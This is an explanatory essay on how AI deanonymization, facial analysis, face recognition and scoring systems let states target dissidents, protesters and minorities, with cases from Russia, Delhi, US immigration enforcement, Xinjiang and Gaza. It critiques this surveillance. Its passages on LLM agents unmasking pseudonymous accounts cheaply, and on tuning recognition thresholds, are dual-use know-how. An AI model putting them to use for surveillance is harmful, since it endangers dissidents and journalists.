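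The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67% recall). It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. At that price, a government could run the agent on 10,000 pseudonymous critics for $10,000 to $40,000.

The effort needed to identify pseudonymous writers had been their main protection. A skilled investigator could already unmask some of them, but only by spending hours on each, so governments would do this only for important targets. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could now use AI to link accounts to their owners and put dissidents, journalists and activists under surveillance. The Russian soldiers who detained Oleksii Polukhin in Kherson searched his phone and learned which Telegram channel he ran. If an AI agent could link a channel to its administrator,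 soldiers could know the administrator's name before they reached the checkpoint.

Lermen and colleagues write that the edited profiles they tested are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity, and so may write more freely about their jobs and home towns than somebody in hiding would. The researchers did not test anything like a Telegram channel in an occupied city. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent found between 25% and 52% of people, with a precision between 72% and 90%.

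They also ran the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The researchers had no list of right answers, so they checked each match by hand. They judged that the agent had correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried and had named two others wrongly. The result is more realistic because these people had not publicly linked the interviews to their names themselves, but scientists describing their research have usually published that work under their own names.

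Lermen and colleagues argue that an attacker's rate of right guesses would fall on harder targets but its rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, because a well-calibrated attacker gives no answer when the evidence is thin. Even if they are right, a larger share of the people named would be wrong. If the agent again named 25 wrong people among 338 harder profiles but found only 50 of the right ones, a third of the people it named would have no connection to the accounts.

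In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen suggests that people who depend on a pseudonym ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. A city, a job, a conference and an unusual hobby may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. This advice is useful but hard to follow, because a dissident who leaves out all details about local officials and events may have little worth saying.

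### Politics from faces

Faces are much harder to change or conceal than posts. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures from Facebook and a dating website, along with self-reported political views, for 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Kosinski cropped each picture around the face and used an existing facial recognition program to turn it into a list of 2,048 numbers. Engineers normally compare such lists to tell whether two pictures show the same person, but Kosinski fitted a model that used them to separate conservatives from liberals. He then tested it on people whose pictures were not used to fit it.

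In the result that made headlines, Kosinski's program was given one liberal and one conservative and picked out which was which 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is not the same as being right about 72% of people. People score about 55% on similar tasks, and a 100-question personality questionnaire scored 66%. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the program still scored 69%.

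Kosinski also left out everyone who was hard to classify. On the dating website, 17% of users called themselves centrists, 26% said they didn't know, and others chose labels such as "Green" or "Libertarian", which together made up about half of the users. The Facebook sample was even stricter, including only people who gave consistent answers to three questions about their politics. A program used on passers-by would also scan the kinds of people Kosinski excluded.

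Biometric Update's *Close-set eyes, thin mouth, sharp nose* reports that the technology publication VentureBeat called the study "outlandish" and linked it to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The article also notes that the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, treated eyeglasses as a reason to kill people.

Other critics thought that the program had picked up how people present themselves, rather than anything about their faces. People choose their own profile pictures, and their pose, expression, make-up or beard may vary with their politics. Kosinski's own data gave this some support, since head direction alone distinguished liberals from conservatives 58% of the time, and expression alone 57%. Kosinski replied that the cause matters little for privacy, because few people could keep up a different expression all the time,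 even if they knew which one revealed their politics.

Two later studies tested the objection. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) trained a program on photographs of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. It classified people as left-wing or right-wing with 61% accuracy, where chance would give 50%. At first it was 65% accurate on men, but a map of the image areas that most influenced it showed that it was relying on their shirt collars. When the researchers cropped the pictures again to leave only the face, the extra accuracy disappeared. Among members of the Danish parliament, whose photographs were not used in training, the program correctly classified 61% of the women and 57% of the men.

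Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, photographed people under laboratory conditions and obtained usable data on 591 of them. Participants wore the same black T-shirts, pulled back their hair, took off jewellery and make-up, shaved if necessary, and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. After allowing for age, gender and ethnicity, the program's predictions correlated with participants' politics at 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human raters reached 0.21 with the same pictures. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences in participants' politics. When the researchers applied the program to pictures of 3,401 politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences.

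The critics were mostly right about the size of the effect. Some link between faces and politics seems to remain under strict conditions, although the laboratory sample was young, mostly liberal and drawn from one American university. But the link is far too weak to classify individuals, and the program's large advantage over human judges disappeared once everyone was photographed in the same pose and T-shirt. A regime looking for its opponents would learn more from a photograph by identifying the person in it and then reading what they have written.

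## Biometric identification and its use against protesters

Face recognition can put a name to a photograph far more accurately than any program can guess a person's politics from their face. It can therefore take over identifying and locating members of a group, which are two of the four steps in targeting people by affiliation.

### How a program puts a name to a face

A detector finds each face in the image and crops it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers called a vector (2,048 numbers in the program Kosinski used). Developers train the network so that photographs of the same person produce more similar vectors than photographs of different people. The program scores how similar the new vector is to the vector of every photograph in a database and discards photographs that score below a threshold the operator has chosen. It ranks the rest by score in a candidate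 list. An officer may pick someone from the list or reject everyone on it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial face recognition algorithms. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) calls a search with a similarity threshold of zero "investigation" and a search with a higher one "identification". At zero, the program always returns the closest faces, even if the right person is not in the database, so a human has to judge them. Nobody could check a candidate list for every passenger in a busy station, so a system that scans crowds needs a threshold high enough that most searches return nothing.

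A one-to-one check compares a face with a single record, as a passport gate does. A one-to-many search compares it with a whole database and needs no cooperation from the person. It also has many more chances to go wrong. NIST's one-to-one test compares systems at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, according to the vendor ROC (2025). If police used that setting to search a database, the chance that a stranger would match at least one record is roughly

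1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

where *f* is the false match rate per comparison and *N* is the number of records. With 12 million records the chance is above 99.99%, and the stranger would match about 12 people on average. To reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000, the rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 12 billion. Operators of large searches therefore need much stricter thresholds, which make the program miss more of the people it should find.

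Police can search retrospectively, by comparing a saved image with a database to identify the person in it. They can also search live, by comparing everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist to find where someone they already know is at that moment.

### Error rates in tests and in the street

A missed match is a failure to return someone who is in the database, while a false match returns the wrong person. In an earlier NIST round with 75 systems, the top algorithm, from the French company IDEMIA, had an error rate of 0.16% on a database of 1.6 million mugshots and 0.35% on one of visa and border photographs, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA Tops 1:N Accuracy Ranking in Latest FRVT Evaluation*. These are probably rates of missed matches, which NIST measures at a fixed rate of false matches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that in the August 2026 round, which included a database of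 12 million people, its errors on border photographs were more than 40% lower than in 2025. A police force may be using an older or weaker algorithm than the top-ranked one.

Face recognition is less accurate on street images because the people in them are not posing. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A protester may be looking down, moving, wearing a mask or standing so far away that the face covers only a few pixels. The vector then carries less information about the person, and the right record may score below the threshold. Police can lower the threshold, but that increases false matches.

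Even with a low false-match rate, most alerts can be wrong when a system scans a crowd. Suppose that 20,000 people walk past a live camera, 20 of them are on a watchlist, and the system recognises 18 of those 20. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 1,000 of the others, it will raise about 60 false alerts. Only 18 of its roughly 78 alerts, or 23%, will be correct, for the same reason as in the imaginary town with the banned party.

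Errors also affect some groups more than others. *Facial recognition*, by the campaign group CIVICUS, describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 because of a wrong match. It also cites error rates of up to 34.4% for darker-skinned women, but that figure appears to come from research on programs that guess a person's gender rather than identify them.

### How a crowd becomes a list

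People who attend an opposition rally mostly support the opposition, and people who go to a mosque every Friday are mostly Muslim. Anyone who can identify the crowd gets a list of likely members without inferring anyone's beliefs. This also avoids much of the problem of low base rates, because a group that makes up 2% of a population may make up 90% of the people at its own meeting.

The list will include some reporters, police officers and passers-by. But someone who appears at four out of five meetings is unlikely to be there by chance, so repeated searches reduce these errors.

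The European Court of Human Rights treats information about taking part in a peaceful protest as data that reveal political opinions. According to a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which the court has quoted, assemblies used to give participants some protection against being singled out. Police have long filmed protests, but officers used to have to recognise the faces themselves. Software can now identify many or all participants automatically.

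Face recognition can name only people whose photographs are in the database, so ordinary registries matter again. The identity card that Lentz designed had a photograph on it, but an official needed the name or number to find the record. With face recognition, an official can find the record from a photograph. According to CIVICUS, a Czech campaign group revealed in 2023 that police had secretly used software to match pictures with identity card and travel databases.

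### Russia

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. The figure held a banner protesting against the charge. The next day the anti-extremism unit of the underground police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name him, but within two days the police had his name and home address. On 30 August they went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later arrested him at an underground station. He said officers told him the face recognition cameras had identified him.

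A Moscow court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether police had used face recognition to identify Glukhin, a protester. Russian law did not require them to record its use, and their report did not explain how they had identified him. The court accepted that they had used it, because nothing else explained how quickly they identified him and the government never denied it. The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. Russian law allowed police to process biometric data for any offence, however minor, and Glukhin had harmed nobody. The court held that live face recognition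 requires the highest level of justification.

The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* did not ban police use of face recognition, and the court expressly declined to decide whether such use could be justified in general. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as condemning blanket use against protesters unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards exist. Under that reading, a government could keep scanning crowds if it wrote better rules.

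The ruling did not restrain Russia either, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and stopped corresponding with the court. By then Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live face recognition. CIVICUS reports that the technology has spread from five Russian regions to 62 since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that police use it to stop past protesters who may be on their way to another protest. A report quoted in the judgment notes that Russian police do not use face recognition on a large scale against fare dodgers or jaywalkers. This is good evidence that they were looking for opponents, because police concerned with minor offences in general would have pursued those too.

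### Hungary and Iran

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that effectively banned LGBTQI+ Pride events and let the authorities identify attendees with face recognition. Participants risked fines, and organisers up to a year in prison. CIVICUS thought the law might become the first test of the EU's AI Act, which restricts live face recognition. Sexual orientation is a borderline case under the definition of targeting by affiliation, but marching at Pride is also a political act. When a state bans an assembly, attending it becomes an offence, and a correct face match gives the police nearly all the proof they need.

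In 2022, during protests over women's rights, Iran's government announced a plan to link face recognition to its existing biometric database to police women's behaviour in public. CIVICUS does not describe a specific case in which the police identified a woman this way.

### The Delhi protests of 2026

In May 2026 the Indian authorities cancelled the results of the national medical entrance exam after the paper leaked. Tens of thousands of students then joined weeks of protests at Jantar Mantar in Delhi, led by the satirical Cockroach Janta Party. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes drones, a surveillance tower and a police van with eight cameras that matched faces to police databases in real time. One student told Inzamam and Kar that police had detained protesters at a metro station after recognising their bags or masks from footage, a method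 that doesn't require face recognition.

Police told the Supreme Court that their system had matched 2,873 people to existing records between 20 and 26 July, according to Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest*. They denied profiling everyone present and said officers would check each match on the ground before acting. The government's lawyer told the judges that the tool "only captures hardened criminals", according to Live Law's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026).

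That claim is not credible. The software must process everyone the camera sees, because it cannot tell whether a face belongs to a criminal until it has converted the face and compared it with the database. The police figures do not support the claim either. Of the 2,873 people, 92 were allegedly involved in more than ten cases and 47 were "history-sheeters", people the police list as habitual offenders. Even if the two groups do not overlap, they make up less than 5% of the total. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'* reports that the police said they would investigate only those with previous records involving serious offences, which implies that some of the 2,873 had no such record.

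A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, has asked India's Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law to regulate it, as India has no dedicated law on face recognition. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*, Rahim alleges that police did no privacy assessment and had earlier said the technology was for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. If so, police have clearly repurposed it. The court agreed on 13 August to hear the petition, but by the end of that month it had not ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful.

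### The face-scanning app of US immigration officers

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets US immigration officers photograph a person's face and search for it in several government databases. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group, nobody can opt out, and the government keeps the data for 15 years, even on US citizens. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that officers used the app in Minnesota in early 2026, during a campaign that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to about 4,000 arrests.

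The dispute over political targeting is about US citizens who followed and filmed officers in protest. Protect Democracy's *Hilton v. Noem* (2026) alleges that an officer in Maine told one observer, "We have a nice little database," and called her a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it has no database of domestic terrorists, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). In March 2026 Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that he found no evidence that the department kept a database of protesters or had entered the plaintiffs in one. Officials had also disavowed the officers' alleged remarks.

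An ordinary record in a shared system may be enough to get an observer stopped at the border, even if nobody has compiled a list of protesters. Two of the plaintiffs were later stopped at the Canadian border because of an earlier encounter with immigration officers, according to *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (Protect Democracy, 2026), written by the plaintiffs' lawyers. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records to show how ICE's data on a person can reach border officers.

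EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in California with three observers, quotes a memo telling officers to collect images, number plates and identifications of "agitators, protestors, etc." It alleges that the department cancelled observers' memberships in faster airport screening schemes. If true, they lost a benefit because of a lawful protest, which would be a mild form of targeting by affiliation. The Privacy Act forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the records are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. The outcome may depend on that exception, since the department says it monitors threats and obstruction. These remain allegations, and the lawsuit had only begun in July 2026.

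### Number plates

Two of the three observers in the California case say officers photographed their number plates. A plate is easier to identify than a face because the state has linked its unique number to a registered owner, so software only has to read the characters and look them up. The software can misread a dirty plate, but it does not have to judge whether two people look alike.

The American company Flock sells networks of cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. Each reading has a time and place, so an investigator can look up where one car has been, or list every car that stopped near a union office or a mosque. The second kind of search can lead from a gathering to the car owners' names and addresses, much like identifying the faces in a crowd. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, argue that the company promised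 to read number plates but built surveillance that can track dissenters, and that the law lags behind. Plate readings identify a car rather than its driver, and they miss people who came by bus.

### The police case and the proposed safeguards

When a camera has recorded a stabbing and no witness knows the attacker, a face search may be the quickest way to get a name. In *Glukhin*, the European judges considered it beyond dispute that fighting crime, especially organised crime and terrorism, depends to a great extent on modern identification techniques. The UN report is much more critical of face recognition, but it too would let police search existing footage of an assembly for people suspected of serious crimes. CIVICUS replies that the security argument does not stand up to scrutiny. Its examples show that governments abuse the technology, but they don't rule out that it also catches violent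 criminals. It is harder to say how many it catches, partly because sources such as the Delhi affidavit give the number of matches rather than the number of crimes solved.

Police forces that defend face recognition usually propose that officers treat a match only as a lead and confirm it by other means. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. One of its detectives arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and he later showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The written policy did not prevent the arrest, but a court may now make it expensive for police to ignore such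 policies.

Confirming matches protects people who are misidentified, as Osorio was, but it would not have helped Glukhin, who was correctly identified. Limiting what police may search for is more useful to peaceful protesters. The UN report recommends restricting searches to serious crimes such as violence, requiring immediate deletion of everyone else's data, and having an independent body, preferably a court, authorise each use. Such a rule would have protected Glukhin, whose offence was not even criminal. But if "serious" means only that the law allows a long sentence, the rule would not have protected Kotov, because Russia had made repeated protest punishable by years in prison.

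All these rules depend on police recording their searches. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* describes how secrecy about surveillance makes it difficult or impossible for defendants to challenge the resulting evidence, and Glukhin could show what had happened only because the judges were willing to infer it. A court that learns how a system works can stop its use. In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires suspended the city's face recognition system because it gave police access to millions of biometric records without a warrant. Police had used the system against trade unionists, journalists and leaders of human rights groups.

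## Joining an inferred label to an identified person

To target someone by affiliation, a persecutor needs a label, such as "supports the banned party", and a named person to attach it to. Police can start with the label by inferring a pseudonymous writer's politics from their account and then trying to identify them. Or they can start with the person by scoring everyone in a population register on whatever data the state holds. Starting from a register avoids the need to identify pseudonymous writers, but most of the people scored do not belong to the group.

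### Ten million people

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 2% (200,000) belong to a banned religious movement. The police run a classifier over data on everyone. A loose setting flags 80% of members and 20% of everyone else, while a strict setting flags 30% of members and 1% of everyone else. All these rates are assumptions, though the loose ones are close to GPT-4o's best result on American Reddit users.

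Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*, which is the share of non-members that the classifier flags by mistake:

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| | 2% movement, loose setting | 2% movement, strict setting | Two equal parties, loose setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 160,000 | 60,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Others flagged | 1,960,000 | 98,000 | 1,000,000 |
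| Members missed | 40,000 | 140,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 38% | 80% |

With the loose setting, about four in five flags are correct for the parties, but only one in thirteen is correct for the movement. The strict setting's flags are much more accurate, but it misses 140,000 of the 200,000 members.

Recall divided by the false positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the movement. That factor is 4 for the loose setting and 30 for the strict one. Before any flag, the odds that a random resident belongs are 1 to 49. A strict flag raises them to 30 to 49, a 38% probability. For a flag to be right nine times in ten, it would have to multiply the odds by 441. With 80% recall, that means wrongly flagging fewer than 2 in every 1,000 non-members. The tests of political inference from Reddit and Debate.org fell far short of that.

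If the data come from pseudonymous accounts, errors in identifying people add to the errors in labeling them. The AI agent that Lermen and colleagues tested named the right person for 67% of accounts and the wrong person for 7%. Suppose that everyone has one account and that the agent does equally well on the 158,000 accounts the strict setting flags. This is a generous assumption, because the test accounts were unusually easy to identify. The police would then have the names of about 117,000 people, about 40,000 of them members. Precision would fall only from 38% to 34%, but the police would have found only one member in five.

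A state that requires identity papers to register SIM cards avoids most of this loss, because phone companies have already linked each number to a name. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, says Myanmar's military government tracks people it calls terrorists using systems including SIM registration, digital identity cards and a log of overnight guests.

### Uses for an inaccurate list

Police can use a list of suspected members to decide whom to search even if 62%, or even 92%, of the people on it are not members. If they can search 10,000 phones a day, searching everyone in the country would take 1,000 days, searching the loose list 212, and searching the strict list 16. A random search finds a member of the movement one time in 50, compared with one time in 13 for the loose list and more than one time in three for the strict list. If a phone search exposes 90% of members and wrongly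 incriminates 2% of the others, searching the strict list would identify 54,000 members and about 2,000 people who have nothing to do with the movement. About 96% of the people identified would be members, compared with 38% of those on the strict list.

Some police already use software to choose whom to stop. In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) reports that units of the US Border Patrol analyse financial data and have local police pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a particular crime. Police could use a score for religion or politics to pick out drivers in the same way.

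The calculation assumes that the search can distinguish members from non-members. A phone that shows its owner running a banned channel is fairly good evidence. But an interrogator who assumes that everyone on the list is guilty will get confessions from members and non-members alike, so the police will believe that everyone on the list is a member when only 38% are.

A regime could also skip the checking and detain all 158,000 people. That would take prison space and labour, and it would make enemies. How much this matters to the regime probably depends on who the 98,000 non-members are. In practice, a classifier wrongly flags the people who most resemble members, such as their relatives and neighbours or others of the same ethnicity, rather than people at random. If the regime already distrusts those people, it may hardly regard detaining them as a mistake.

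Frightening people takes even less accuracy. Members are 30 times as likely as non-members to be flagged on the strict setting, and four times as likely on the loose one. So however low the precision is, people can reduce their danger by leaving the movement or giving up anything that looks like membership. But the loose setting also flags one non-member in five, and people who expect trouble whatever they do have less reason to obey.

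### Xinjiang's policing platform

Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so police in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, did not need software to find out who was Uyghur. They used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to choose whom to investigate among people they could already identify by name.

In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the police app that supplies data to the platform and found that officers attached a wide range of details to each person's identity card number. Some of the platform's rules were very simple. For example, if someone drove a car registered to another person, the platform could prompt officers to investigate the driver. A rule like this needs little artificial intelligence, but it does need records of the car, the driver and the identity card to be linked in one system.

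The best figures on what followed come from the China Cables, internal Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published in 2019. In about a week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the results after officials had carried out their checks:

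| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" centres | 15,683 |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 |
| Criminally detained | 706 |
| Officials temporarily unable to act | 5,508 |

By these figures, officials could have cleared at most 419 people, under 2% of those flagged. They interned or detained 87% of the people flagged, excluding the 5,508 unresolved cases. ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* notes the "bureaucratic prose" the documents use to record internment on this scale.

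A separate leaked list suggests that the platform's 87% success rate did not come from finding people who were planning violence. Human Rights Watch obtained the list from an anonymous source. It covers more than 2,000 Uyghurs held in Aksu prefecture between 2016 and 2018. The reasons for detention included having "complex social ties" and being "born after the 1980s", according to the South China Morning Post, and the authorities had listed only about 10% of the people for terrorism or extremism.

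A check can correct almost nothing when people are flagged for reasons of this kind. An officer can confirm that a man is young or has many acquaintances, and the flag will then count as accurate. The calculations for the imaginary country assumed that the classifier could be right or wrong about a fact, membership of the movement. In Xinjiang the authorities seem to have treated suspicion itself as the fact. The platform automated much of the work of identifying people, and its checkpoints and cameras helped locate them. Officials decided what counted as suspicious and detained people, and their verification stage removed very few.

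The documents are very probably real. Linguists and document experts checked them for ICIJ, and one of them, James Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they fully matched the official templates he had seen. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that the Chinese government told the Guardian the documents were "pure fabrication and fake news". China's embassy in London denied that there were any detention camps but acknowledged "vocational education and training centres", so the dispute is partly about what happened inside those centres.

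Police elsewhere in China have been buying similar technology. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026), of the research group C4ADS, found from government purchasing records that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that they were acquiring biometric systems that use AI in all four. Kondi argues that such records are more direct evidence of the state's choices than victims' testimony or press reports. But they cannot show how many people the systems flagged or what happened to them.

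### Geedge Networks and MESA Lab

In Xinjiang the police flagged people mostly for what they had done or who they were. Two closely linked Chinese organisations, the company Geedge Networks and MESA Lab, a research laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have been working on predicting what people will do. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet censorship system, founded Geedge in 2018. More than 100,000 of the two organisations' internal documents leaked, and journalists and researchers published findings from them in September 2025.

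Geedge's main product is a device that telecoms operators install on their networks. It uses deep packet inspection, examining network traffic to see which sites and apps people use. Other software lets officials query the results. In 2022 Geedge and MESA Lab began testing additional features in Xinjiang, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). One draws a graph of a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and the apps and websites they use. Another alerts officials when a particular person enters a certain area, changes SIM card, calls abroad or uses tools to get round censorship. A third maps the locations of a monitored group's members to spot unusual gatherings.

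These alerts avoid the low-base-rate problem because officials have already chosen whom to watch. A report that a named woman has changed her SIM card is nearly always true. The software automates the work of locating her, and any mistake about whether she belongs on the list was made when someone put her there.

Prediction brings the problem back. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, studied minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring whether large language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people deemed "harmful", and so anticipate what those people would do next and with whom. The documents show an aim and some experiments, not a working system. In 2024 the teams complained of too few advanced processors and moved towards knowledge graphs, which store facts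 and the links between them in a fixed form. (Whether sanctions and export rules caused that shortage is a matter for the section on export controls.)

Benson and Goldstein are unsure how accurate such predictions are and think they may be less accurate than the designers hope. They still expect harm, because suspicious inferences would lead officials to target harmless people and would spread fear. This fits the arithmetic above. Geedge's system can also give each internet user a reputation score based on their online activity, according to a passage from the research group InterSecLab quoted in OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools*. Officials could use these scores to rank people for closer scrutiny, starting with the lowest score and stopping when they run out of staff.

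Geedge has sold its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Global Voices reports that local staff can choose which tools to block, but that Geedge's engineers manage the systems remotely and students at MESA Lab have had access to data on the clients' internet users. So data on one country's citizens may be used in research on how to monitor another's.

There is little evidence that these exports have led to arrests. In *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, Tong and Cai (2025) found no direct evidence that officials in Myanmar had used Geedge's technology to target activists, though they thought the technology made this possible. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the military arrested at least 1,657 people between March and May 2025 using "AI-powered targeting technology", a figure that covers the military's systems in general. One of them, the Person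 Scrutinising and Monitoring System, is meant to link a face caught on camera to an identity, phone records and past locations. The group describes much of what AI adds to these systems as potential or likely.

Its firmer example involves an ordinary registry, the October 2024 census, which the military used to identify and track dissidents, particularly state employees who had joined the strike movement after the 2021 coup. The state didn't need a classifier to infer these employees' politics because it already knew who had stopped coming to work. It needed to know where they were.

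### Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the Israeli army used a score to choose whom to kill in Gaza. His six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, described a program called Lavender, which rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known militants, such as being in a WhatsApp group with another known militant or changing phones often, and looked for other people who shared them. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

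Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the program had chosen a name. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation.

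A precision of 90% is very high for a group this small. Gaza had a little over two million people, so the marked group was under 2% of the population, a share similar to that of the movement in the imaginary country. The army had much richer data than Reddit comments, which may explain part of the result. The figure also depends on what the checkers accepted as affiliation. Abraham's sources said that the program sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

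Lavender identified targets automatically, and another program, Where's Daddy?, helped locate them by alerting officers when a marked man entered his family home. People chose the examples of militants that Lavender learned from, set the score above which it marked someone, and carried out the strikes. The army measured the error rate once and then accepted it. Abraham reported that its officers also accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

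The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that its analysts independently checked whether each target was lawful. The Guardian published this reply, then reported on a 2023 lecture in which a senior data scientist in Israeli military intelligence described using machine learning to find unknown militants from known ones. He stressed that people made the decisions. His lecture makes it hard to accept that the army used no such system, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked the names. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Lavender and three related tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked breaking the laws of war.

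Those laws permit attacks on an armed group's fighters, so killing a fighter because he belongs to one is not in itself persecution. But a person can be connected with Hamas without fighting for it. Hamas governed Gaza, and its ministries employed policemen and clerks. A program that marks a policeman as a target because his phone records resemble a fighter's has singled him out by affiliation, and an officer who has 20 seconds to review the target is unlikely to notice.

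### Whether errors hold a regime back

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that errors like these limit what AI can do for dictators. Any scoring system needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags innocent people, who become angry and learn that obedience does not keep them safe, while a high one misses real opponents. Having people check each flag avoids some mistakes, but it creates a backlog and gives up the speed that made the system attractive. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to repeatedly tighten control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it.

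They think better software will not remove the problem, because real threats are rare. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It would catch nearly all ten and falsely flag about 10,000 others, so about one flag in a thousand would be right. The data would also get worse. People who know the authorities are watching change their slang, leave their phones at home or meet in person, so a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date. Local officials also have reasons to hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on what their superiors want to hear.

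The arithmetic is right for a search for people planning to overthrow a government, but not for a search for everyone in a religion or party. With the same 99% accuracy, if a group made up 2% of the population, about two in three of the people flagged would be members. A regime that counts every believer as an enemy therefore has a much easier statistical task than one looking for ten conspirators.

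Their main evidence that mistakes provoke a political backlash is China's "Health Code", the phone app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the covid pandemic. A red code could confine someone at home without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Anger at such controls built up until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The lockdowns themselves had also exhausted people, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about mistaken codes. The clearest abuse was deliberate. Officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings, and to do that they only had to know who the customers were.

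The Health Code also applied to everyone, including the majority whose acceptance the government depends on. In Xinjiang, the platform's mistakes fell on a minority with very little political influence. The leaked files from 2017 support Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about data quality, since a system that treats youth as suspicious is of little use for identifying dangerous people. Yet officials relied on it to intern more than 15,000 people in a week, and the bad data made the repression less informed and probably larger.

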